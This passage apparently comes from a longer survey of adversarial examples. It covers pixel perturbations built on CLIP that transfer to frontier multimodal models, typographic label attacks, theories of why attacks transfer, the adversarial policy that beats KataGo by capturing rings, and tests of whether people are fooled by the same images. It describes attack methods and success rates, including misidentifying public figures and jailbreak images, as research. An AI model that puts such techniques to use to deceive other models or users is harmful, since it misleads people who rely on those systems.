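In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tried this on production systems. They started from CLIP's image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers. Because CLIP compares pictures with text, the target can be another picture or a phrase. The team changed a photograph's pixels, usually by at most 8/255, until several public versions of CLIP represented it much like the target. They deliberately used techniques about a decade old to find out how little an attacker needs.

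In one test, the team altered eight photographs of famous historical events to match the phrase "fake news" and asked six models whether the pictures were authentic. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview called them fake every time, GPT-5.4 did so 67.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 37.5% of the time. Calling them fake isn't entirely wrong, since the pictures had been altered.

A cleaner test used photographs of ten public figures, each altered to match each of the other nine. Four models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases. They named the attacker's chosen person in between 22% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 54% (Grok 4.2) of cases. The test excluded GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they refuse to identify people.

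The lower figures are more informative. An alteration could make two models misclassify an image for unrelated reasons, but they would rarely give it the same wrong label unless both responded to the alteration in much the same way.

A stronger attack followed in September 2026. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered photographs to resemble unrelated target pictures and asked ten frontier models to describe them. An attack succeeded if a language model acting as judge found the description similar enough to the same model's description of the target. The average success rate was 77.1%, with a budget of 16/255. For six of the models, the team also tried smaller budgets:

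| Model | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 40.0% | 63.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53.0% | 67.0% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.0% | 72.0% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59.0% | 71.0% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.0% | 67.0% | 79.7% |

More reasoning didn't reliably protect the models. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort, and extra effort didn't consistently help Claude Opus 4.8 either. This fits McDonald and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning may only build on a representation the attack has already corrupted.

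*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) reported success rates of 93% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini-3.5-Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 for an attack built without querying those models. The tests used only 100 pairs of pictures and a looser definition of success. Such choices affect the rates a lot. One older method worked 42.8% of the time on Claude 4.6 in tests by Nie and colleagues, but only 9% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests, despite the looser definition. Companies have since released newer models. The results are good evidence that attacks transfer across model families, but the exact percentages mean much less.

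The alterations aren't always invisible. Zhang and colleagues note that attacks on CLIP tend to leave faint features that people can notice in high-resolution pictures, and suggest this may partly explain why the attacks transfer to other models. When Nie and colleagues amplified their own alterations, outlines of objects from the target picture appeared. So part of what the models share may be an ordinary concept, which the attack triggers with outlines too faint to change a person's answer.

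### Aiming at what models have in common

Earlier attacks on multimodal models mostly tried to match the target in CLIP's final layer. Nie and colleagues used the similarity measure CKA to compare the last five layers of two CLIP encoders with those of two open multimodal models. Some layers just before the last were more alike across these models than the final layers were, so the team targeted several late layers instead. With the rest of the attack unchanged, using several late layers of the image encoders raised the average success rate on six models from 60.7% to 71.2%.

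If attacks transfer best when they target what models have in common, then as models become more alike, they could come to share weaknesses as well as concepts. A picture that fools one strong model would be more likely to fool the others, and a second model would be less useful for checking the first.

The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. The team chose the layers by their similarity to the final layer of the same encoder, not to any layer of the models under attack, and outsiders can't measure how similar CLIP is to GPT-5.4 or Claude. Matching several layers may also work because it stops the attack from relying on the quirks of one. Using several encoders has a similar benefit. The average success rate was 81.4% with three CLIP encoders and as low as 60.0% with one.

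*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers by measuring which regions of a picture each was most sensitive to under attack. Ordinary classifiers showed almost no similarity to one another or to adversarially trained ones, and attacks transferred weakly between them. Adversarially trained classifiers were sensitive to similar regions even when their designs differed, and a simple attack on one often worked on another. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that attacks built on adversarially trained models transfer better, and warns that such training may make models' features more alike. Adversarial training can therefore make each model harder to fool but leave many models with the same weakness.

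### The same mistakes from different representations

Two networks can be fooled by all the same altered images without having similar representations. Suppose network A represents each picture by two numbers and answers "cat" when the first is positive. Network B computes the same two numbers but stores them in the opposite order, so it answers "cat" when the second is positive. The networks give the same answer to every picture, so any change to the pixels that fools A also fools B. But if an attacker changes A's answer by lowering its first number directly, the same change inside B has no effect on the answer, because B doesn't use its first number to decide.

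Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove a general version of this. A network's score is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x and w holds the weights that read it. A second network has the same representation, rotated at random, and reads it with correspondingly rotated weights. Attacks on the input transfer perfectly. If an attacker copies the best internal change from the first network to the second, its effect there, as a fraction of the original effect, averages zero and has a typical size of

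1/√H

where H is the number of dimensions. With 512 dimensions, that is about 4%, and it is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

Real classifiers behaved similarly in a test of ten copies of ResNet-18, each trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Attacks on the pixels worked almost as well on the other copies as on the copy used to create them, while attacks on internal layers mostly failed to transfer. Those that did transfer were mainly attacks on the first layer, where the copies had probably diverged least.

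Successful transfer is therefore evidence that two networks respond alike to altered pictures, but not that they represent the pictures alike. Similar representations also don't guarantee transfer. Gupta and colleagues found CKA similarity scores as high as 0.99 between some independently developed language models, yet internal attacks overwhelmingly failed to transfer between them. CKA ignores how representations are rotated, but internal attacks depend on that rotation. Internal attacks did transfer between versions of one Llama model that had different additional training and whose representations pointed in nearly the same directions.

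This may explain why some images that fool one model fail on others. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested images designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. The images worked on the models used to build them but on almost none of more than 40 others, even when two models had the same image encoder. Gupta and colleagues point to the adapter, which converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Adapters differ greatly between models, so an image that relies on one adapter's quirks fails with another.

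Attacks that change what a model recognises may avoid this problem because they make the encoder's output resemble its output for a real picture. An adapter that correctly handles real pictures of a market will probably also pass on "market" when an altered photograph produces nearly the same encoder output. If so, these attacks transfer because the later parts of each model work properly.

### Explanations for transfer

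Ilyas and colleagues proposed that one altered image fools many networks because the networks learn the same fragile patterns. If so, two networks trained on different datasets should share an error only when the same patterns predict the same labels in both datasets. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) found roughly this in models that classify sensor readings. Attacks transferred well between models trained on the same dataset and poorly between models trained on different ones.

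But shared training data isn't enough to make an attack transfer between models. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) constructed a dataset on which two models were both easy to fool, but with different changes. An attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both models at once. The models could evidently solve the same task with different fragile features. Li and colleagues found poor transfer between training methods, which also suggests that data alone doesn't determine whether an attack transfers.

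Some results also suggest that the shared features aren't especially fragile. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) used classifiers with varying amounts of adversarial training to build attacks. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label transferred far better when the source classifier was slightly robust than when it was ordinary. This is hard to explain if transfer depends only on the most fragile patterns. However, larger changes can still reverse a feature that survives very small ones, so the result corrects the account of Ilyas and colleagues more than it refutes it.

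A different explanation is that attacks exploit superposition, the overlap between features inside a network, and that different networks overlap their features in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues trained toy classifiers from different random starting points and varied which inputs tended to be active together. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their overlapping features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs were active in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern governed which classes' inputs were active together, the networks arrived at almost the same arrangement, apart from rotation, and 98% transferred. Image classifiers trained from different starting points also developed similar patterns of overlap, such as placing "cat" close to "dog".

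On this account, a model's weaknesses depend mainly on which features occur together in its training data. Two collections with no pictures in common could produce the same weaknesses if dogs appeared with grass, and cars with roads, equally often in both. Researchers could test the two explanations by drawing two training sets from one source, with the same kinds of dog but very different surroundings. The faint patterns that predict "dog" would mostly remain, so if they are the cause, attacks should still transfer between models trained on the two sets. If superposition is the cause, transfer should decline.

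The simplest explanation is that the models contain similar parts. According to *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), many multimodal models use image encoders trained by CLIP's method. A model that reuses such an encoder would inherit many of its errors, whatever data the rest of the model was trained on. A model whose encoder was trained by a different method on different pictures should avoid many of those errors, even if it had learned the same concepts.

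Similar encoders don't fully explain why one altered image fools different models, though. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that encoders differ in which regions of a picture they treat as important, and that the multimodal model LLaVA relies on different regions from those its encoder highlights. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy therefore hid parts of a picture, recorded how a model's answers changed, and concentrated the attack on the regions that affected the answers most. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack succeeded 70% of the time with a map of regions from Claude itself and 64% with one from the open model Qwen3-VL, but only 19% without a map. The two models apparently rely on many of the same regions, despite the differences often found between encoders.

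These explanations can all be true. The shared weakness could lie in similar encoders and consist of fragile patterns or overlapping features. For closed models, similar encoders and overlapping internet data seem the most likely cause, but no one can check this until the makers publish more about both. Researchers could test the explanations on open models by training one encoder design on very different picture collections, and training several designs by different methods on a single collection.

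### Multimodal neurons and written labels

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and others described units in CLIP that respond to a photograph of a thing, a drawing of it and its written name. They called these units multimodal neurons. Such a unit seems closer to a human concept than a detector for fur or curved edges does, but it also gives attackers a new way to fool the model. In the study's best-known example, CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod.

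An older classifier that couldn't recognize written words could not have made this mistake. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, and words in a picture often match its caption, so they were presumably a good clue to the right answer. People also use labels, for instance to tell salt from sugar, but they don't take a label as evidence that an apple is a music player. CLIP had learned to connect the word, the drawing and the object, but not when the word is good evidence of what a picture shows.

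Later models still make this error. The *SCAM* (2025) dataset contains photographs of the same real scenes with and without misleading handwritten words. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of the same weakness in household robots, the words lowered accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 models.

Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested whether the meaning of misleading text in a picture matters or only its appearance. They gave two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B, 600 questions about pictures with such text. The models averaged 88.9% accuracy without the text and 57.1% with it. Changing the text's appearance but not its meaning, for example by blurring or rotating it, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Replacing it with a vaguer word, scrambling it or deleting it raised accuracy to 86.6%. In a separate experiment, text unrelated to the question influenced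 the answer much less. The models were therefore responding to what the words meant, as one would expect if the error comes from an abstract concept and not from visual clutter.

The error also appears in newer uses, such as detecting AI-generated pictures. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) found that a written label or instruction could mislead models, and did so more often than random text.

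At least some multimodal models seem to inherit the weakness from their image encoders. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* identified components of CLIP's encoder that mainly carry information about written words. Adjusting these components, without retraining, made CLIP better at classifying pictures of objects with misleading written labels. The same adjustment to the encoders of several larger models improved their answers to questions about such pictures.

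These tests don't cover the strongest current models, which may be better at telling a label from the thing it is attached to. The ability to read lets a paper label mislead a model, but it can also help the model resist pixel attacks. Zhang and colleagues found this protection in production models. When they altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, every model they tested avoided the mistake, probably because it could read the text. Altering the whole screenshot worked unless the question directed the model to the article's words. For pictures of medicine boxes, the team had to raise the limit on pixel changes to 32/255, four times the usual limit.

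## A test case: Go programs that beat champions and lose to a simple trick

In the board game Go, the rules settle whether a player can capture a group of stones, whereas nobody can define a cat exactly and people can disagree about whether an altered photograph still shows one. An attacker in Go can only make legal moves, and a program's strength is easy to measure by counting wins. The best programs are also far stronger than any person, so their failures can't be put down to a general lack of skill. Tseng, McLean and colleagues chose Go for these reasons in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). If strength at a task were enough to produce concepts that withstand attack, we would expect to find such concepts in the best Go programs.

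### Liberties, living groups and rings

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group along the lines are its liberties. A single stone in the open has four liberties, and two connected stones have six. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

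A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it even by playing first, and dead if it can't avoid capture. Players usually make a group live by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties while the other was open. When two opposing groups are locked together and neither has two eyes, the one that runs out of liberties first is usually lost, so players count liberties carefully.

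Most large groups branch like a tree. In a cyclic group, the stones form a large ring, usually around some enemy stones. The same rules apply to a ring as to any other group, and a person counts its liberties in the same way.

### An adversary that plays badly and wins

KataGo is the strongest Go program whose code and weights are public. Its network gives each possible move a probability and estimates the chance of winning. A search then uses these outputs to explore continuations, and each step of the search is called a visit. KataGo learned by playing against itself, training its network to predict the winner and the moves its search preferred.

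Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It started with random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then, as it improved, stronger versions with more search. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could run that network on any position but did not use its weights.

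The first adversary took 20 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

The team then trained an adversary against the patched program. This took 2,223 GPU-days, which they estimated at 14% of KataGo's training compute and Tseng and colleagues later estimated at 10%. The new adversary builds a small group inside an area that KataGo controls and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the adversary slowly encircles from outside and captures by filling its liberties. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%, and that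 estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In one game the team analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 189, with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find.

Without search, KataGo is about as strong as one of Europe's top 100 players, and it lost all 1,000 games to the adversary. With 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than any person, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games with ten million, which takes over an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

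The adversary is a weak Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about beginner level. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong human players, and weak human players beat the adversary. This circle would be very unlikely if the adversary won by playing better Go.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo program on the same server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. People can describe KataGo's flaw in ordinary Go terms, whereas nobody could learn to fool an image classifier by altering a photograph's pixels by hand.

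Other programs share this weakness. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. People have also used the trick against FineArt and Sai. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, adds Golaxy to the list.

### What more search can do

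A Go program's search can find a capture by playing it out, even if its network misjudges the position. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them.

But the fully trained adversary set traps that KataGo had to see further ahead to escape. Against KataGo with ten million visits, the last chance to escape came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves for an earlier adversary against a KataGo with much less search. The team also tested KataGo with a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five. When the capture is too far ahead for the search to reach, the program has to rely on its network's evaluation of the ring, which is wrong.

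### The effect of a single stone

To find where the misjudgement arises, Wang and colleagues edited positions so that a ring was no longer closed. One edit changed the colour of a single stone. It altered the score by at most a point and did not affect the best next moves, the liberties or the fate of any group, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

They then compared the network's internal activity in the two positions. A channel holds one value for each point on the board. At layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels differed when they compared this KataGo with a later version that had trained on rings. As a control, they moved a stone in a position whose ring was already broken, and those channels no longer stood out.

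These channels are clearly related to rings, but they may not be the source of the error, because the two versions of KataGo already began to differ strongly at around layer 21. The team also didn't change the channels' activity to see whether KataGo's moves would change, a kind of test that researchers did run on the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude. Without that test, we can't rule out that the activity at layer 26 is a consequence of the misjudgement.

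### Wu's explanation

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed a cause in a comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023). KataGo's network was convolutional, so each convolution computed a point's new values from that point and its immediate neighbours. Information from further away had to travel one point at a time, over dozens of steps.

A simple way for such a network to count liberties is to pass running totals along a group. If a total of three liberties reaches a stone from the east, and the stone has an empty point just north of it, the network passes four on to the west. Other totals travel in the opposite direction. To get a stone's full count, the network adds the totals that arrive from each side to the stone's own liberties. This works if the group branches like a tree, because a total that has left a stone can never return to it. In a ring, the total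 comes back round, and the network counts the same liberties again.

For example, suppose 16 black stones form a ring along the border of a five-by-five square. Inside, eight white stones surround an empty point at the centre. Outside, white stones fill every point next to the ring except the three beside the middle stones of the top, right and bottom sides. Those three points are the ring's only liberties, because the centre point touches only white stones.

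Now replace the black stone in the top left corner with a white one. The white stones inside are still shut in and Black still has three liberties, but the 15 remaining black stones now form a line with two ends. The running totals for the middle stone on the right give these counts:

| Steps | Broken ring | Closed ring |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| 16 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 |
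| 32 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 6 + 6 = 13 |

The first number in each sum is the stone's own liberty, and the other two are the totals that reach it from either side. After 16 steps, each total in the closed ring has gone around the ring and includes all three liberties, and after 32 steps, it includes each one twice. Stopping after eight steps would give the right answer for this stone, but in the broken ring, a stone at one end needs 13 steps to receive the most distant liberty, and by then the count in the closed ring is already 5.

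The miscount can lose Black the game. Black can capture the eight white stones at any time by playing in the centre, which gives the ring plenty of room to live. A count of 13 makes the capture seem far from urgent, so Black plays elsewhere. White fills one outside liberty, then another. If Black ignores the danger again, White fills the third and captures all 16 black stones.

Wu argues that training put little pressure on the network to correct such a method. He estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, and that a notable case comes up in top professional play only once every few years. Small rings, such as the stones around one eye, are very common, and a network needs only a few layers to recognise them. In a later comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he contrasts two ways of defining a group's liberties. The first is the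 number of different empty points next to the group, and the second is a running sum that never doubles back, with a correction for empty points that touch the group in several places. The first definition is more elegant, but the sum is easier to compute because it doesn't require a record of which stones have already been covered. The two give the same answer on nearly all the positions in KataGo's training.

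When a position is edited to break the ring, KataGo usually evaluates the surrounding group correctly, even if the stones inside are still shut in. This supports the idea that rings are the problem. Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general picture, but had no direct confirmation that KataGo counts this way. But according to Wang and colleagues, a hand-written routine already supplies liberty counts to KataGo's network as part of its input. The error may therefore be less in the count than in the network's evaluation of whether the group is safe, though that evaluation could go wrong on a ring in the same way.

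### Training on rings

If the problem is a lack of examples, training on rings should help. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started about 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings, many of which Wu had prepared by hand. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The network's evaluation of many such positions soon changed greatly. By May 2023, a new version of KataGo with 1,600 visits won all 400 games against the original adversary.

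But that adversary was no longer learning. After Wang and colleagues trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but it now built them at the side of the board instead of in a corner. Tseng and colleagues repeated the process with KataGo versions from December 2023 and May 2024.

They also tested a more thorough defence, starting from the 2022 network. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo with 18% of its practice games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The table gives the share of games the attackers won. A dash means there is no figure for that amount of search.

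| Program under attack | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no training on rings | Original ring attack | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | – | 59% | 42% |
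| KataGo after nine rounds | New ring attack | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | – | – | 78% |

Both defences made attacks harder, especially against a program that searched a lot. But the last adversary in the series took only about a quarter as much computation as the program it beat. The new ring attack in the sixth row took about 5% as much, though it rarely worked at 4,096 visits. The nine rounds of defence also seem to have weakened the program, since the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final version.

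In each round, the improved KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones, provided it had at least 16 visits. It then lost to a new adversary whose rings differed in size, position or the shape of the stones inside. These differences hardly matter to a person. An amateur can defend against any of the ring attacks almost every time by capturing the stones inside before the ring runs out of liberties. If KataGo had learned from the examples to count a ring's liberties correctly, it should also have been able to defend against rings of other sizes. Its defense seems to work mainly against rings like those in its training, much as the language models that trained on tokens at the end of a text resisted poorly when the tokens came at the start.

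Pelrine also repeated these newer attacks, but with more trouble. According to *Positional adversarial training* (2024), another page on the project's website, he needed more than 20 attempts to win a game at 512 visits with the retrained ring attack. The larger ring was easier, and he won at 4,096 visits after two failures.

In the "gift" attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no good reason. It then needs to recapture one stone, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this, and a group that should have been dead comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. Wu's account of rings can't explain the error, since no ring is involved, but a lack of relevant examples might, because the rule very rarely changes the best move. More search protected KataGo better against this attack than against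 rings, and Pelrine could make the gift attack work only when KataGo had a single visit.

### Programs that aren't purely convolutional

Wu also blames convolution, which all the Go programs known to be vulnerable had used. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a program around a vision transformer. Each layer of a transformer can directly combine information from any two points on the board, so it doesn't have to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour. The program trained by self-play for 563 GPU-days, reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and won two of three games against professionals.

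An adversary retrained to beat the transformer won 78% of the games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. So a network can have this weakness without convolution. A transformer could still learn the kind of running total Wu describes, since that is a simple method for almost any network, but its design doesn't force it to.

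Convolution may still make the problem worse. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a purely convolutional network of ten blocks with one in which three of the ten were transformer blocks. Both played the original adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring, 30 times each. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of the games and the mixed one lost 23.91%. The mixed network was also better at judging who would end up owning each point. It did better on another long-range pattern, the ladder, which is a zigzag chase across the board whose outcome can depend on a single distant stone. A simple classifier predicted that outcome correctly 80.01% of the time from the mixed network's internal activity, compared with 59.15% from the convolutional network's.

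The experiment is good evidence that a network's design affects how well it judges rings. But it provides only weak evidence that the mixed network is hard to exploit, because the adversary did no further training against either network, and KataGo's history shows that good results against a fixed adversary may not last long.

KataGo itself has since adopted a transformer network. The network is significantly stronger and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights, according to *Transformers are here: better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. Researchers would have to train a new adversary against it to learn whether it also judges rings correctly, because the vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues built also played well but still lost to a retrained adversary.

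### Self-play as the remaining suspect

With convolution largely ruled out as the root cause, Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself faces opponents with the same blind spots. If KataGo overestimates the safety of its own rings, it also overestimates the safety of its opponent's, so neither side tries to capture one, and neither loses a game that would reveal the mistake. In theory, idealised forms of self-play end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but practical training evidently stops well short of that.

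This suspicion is compatible with Wu's point about rare data. KataGo's data comes from its practice games, so self-play may be why rings are so rare in it. Self-play would also explain why the weakness persisted through so many games.

The experiment by Ju and colleagues also shows that the weakness can arise without self-play. To save computation, they trained both of their 19-by-19 networks on a million games between strong human players instead, and the convolutional network was still badly wrong about rings. Large rings in danger hardly ever appear in either human games or self-play, so the shortage of examples remains the best-supported part of Wu's account.

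But KataGo has trained on examples of rings since 2022, and these alone have not been enough so far to fix the weakness. A ring's size, its eyes and the liberties of the groups around it can vary in many ways, and any one adversary exploits only a few. Tseng and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to find attacks with much less computation and then train on many more of them. In their nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences. The other is to replace self-play with methods in which a program meets many different opponents. If such a program learned to handle rings without anyone showing it one, that would be strong evidence that self-play causes the weakness.

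### Does KataGo have the concept of a living group?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* counts KataGo's failure against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many kinds of learner will come to use the same concepts. Its writer had been certain that programs at this level would have robust versions of Go's basic concepts, such as liberties, living groups and dead groups. These are among the first things a beginner learns, and the game has few other concepts. One reader called the failure "a pretty big strike" against the hypothesis. On that reader's version, any learner that gets close to a natural concept should go on to reach it, but KataGo seems to have settled on something very close to the real concept of a liberty without ever reaching it.

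Others in the discussion drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that KataGo has a good approximation to the human concept of a living group, with a flaw that makes sense in human terms. People can describe the trick in a few sentences about liberties and capturing races, and then use it themselves. If KataGo had no such concept, one might expect the adversary to win through odd moves that nobody could explain. The flaw could arise because Wu's two definitions are both simple, but only one is right about rings, and ordinary games almost never reveal which.

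The edited positions favour the second reading, that KataGo has learned an approximation of the concept but not the concept itself. It evaluates large groups well enough to beat any person, and changing one stone to break a ring can correct its evaluation. That would be hard to explain if it had only memorised common patterns.

The post also described two possibilities. KataGo might have a couple of bugs that some adversarial training could remove, or there might always be another exploit to find, however many problems the developers fix. The later results are closer to the second possibility, though nearly all the reliable attacks still use rings. These results are a problem for the view that KataGo has a single intelligible flaw, which should have been easier to repair. Perhaps KataGo learned separate corrections for different kinds of ring without replacing the faulty method.

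Researchers could check this by looking for the variable that tracks a group's liberties or safety inside one of the networks trained on rings, and comparing its values for familiar and unfamiliar rings. If they set the variable to its correct value and KataGo then saved the ring, the rest of the network must already use the concept properly, and the error would be in how the network computes that variable. If KataGo still played elsewhere, it would understand living groups less well than its results in ordinary games suggest.

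## Are people fooled by the same images?

A network may label an altered photograph of a dog "ostrich". Concluding from this mistake that the network lacks the concept of a dog assumes that people, who have the concept, would not be fooled. If a comparable attack also fooled people, such mistakes would be compatible with having the concept, and adversarial examples would be weaker evidence of what networks understand.

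### Guessing a network's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to predict a network's mistakes. Their first experiments used fooling images, patterns that look like no particular object but that a network confidently labels as one. Participants saw 48 patterns that AlexNet had labelled "bagel", "pinwheel" and so on, and chose between AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other patterns. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The team recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments, and most participants did better than chance.

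Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to that way of counting. When people chose among all 48 labels, about 90% of them counted as agreeing with AlexNet, but two matches out of 48 were enough to count. By the same measure, 45% of blindfolded people would have agreed with it. None of the 335 participants in those experiments matched AlexNet on even half of the images. The average agreement was more modest:

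| Images | Number of options | Agreement with the network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 2 | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 2 | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns, all labels | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Images like television static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with noise in one corner | 2 | 73% | 50% |
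| Objects with an altered surface texture | 2 | 60% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were guessing from colours and simple shapes. They showed 200 people ten of the patterns, each with four possible labels. People given random alternatives chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. Others were given alternatives that fitted the picture about as well as the network's label. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. This group chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

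Images that fool many networks were no easier for people to decipher. The team chose 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label, and again gave people well-matched alternatives to choose from. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on more than 90% of the images, but a network and a person agreed on only about 10%.

So people can see some of what the networks respond to, but that is rarely enough for them to identify one object. Zhou and Firestone suggest that part of the difference comes from the task. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog but doesn't appear to be one, whereas a classifier must pick a label. Having to pick a label is a fair excuse for calling a yellow blob a bagel, but not for mislabelling an altered photograph of a dog, because "dog" was one of the options.

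### Brief glimpses

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people photographs that had each been altered to fool ten networks at once. They added a first stage to the networks that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. Each pixel could change by up to 32/255 of its full range, four times the usual limit. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 0.07 seconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

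Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so the control pictures had the same perturbation turned upside down. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on attacked pictures than on controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same data, and estimates that the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on two networks that the team had not used to build them.

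In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the category it had been altered towards more often than chance, which damage to the picture alone wouldn't explain. But Elsayed and colleagues found that people generally recognised the pictures correctly when they had unlimited time.

### Unhurried choices

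Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They first repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people, who made errors on 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the controls. A perturbation with a budget as large as 32/255 might simply have hidden useful details, so they then used budgets of 2/255 to 16/255 and asked a different question.

In three experiments, each with nearly 400 people, participants compared two altered versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked. For example, a pair might show the same omelette, altered towards "cat" in one picture and towards "truck" in the other. Some questions asked which picture looked more like a cat, and others asked which looked more like a truck. Averaged over all sizes of alteration, people chose the version altered towards the category in the question about 56% of the time. Because the choice within a pair changed with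 the question, a general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture can't explain the result.

At 2/255, people followed the attack on 52% of trials, while a network not used to build the attack followed it on 85.3%. The human effect is statistically reliable but very small, and choosing the more cat-like omelette isn't the same as mistaking an omelette for a cat. When people named altered pictures one at a time, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255.

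### Perturbations from robust networks

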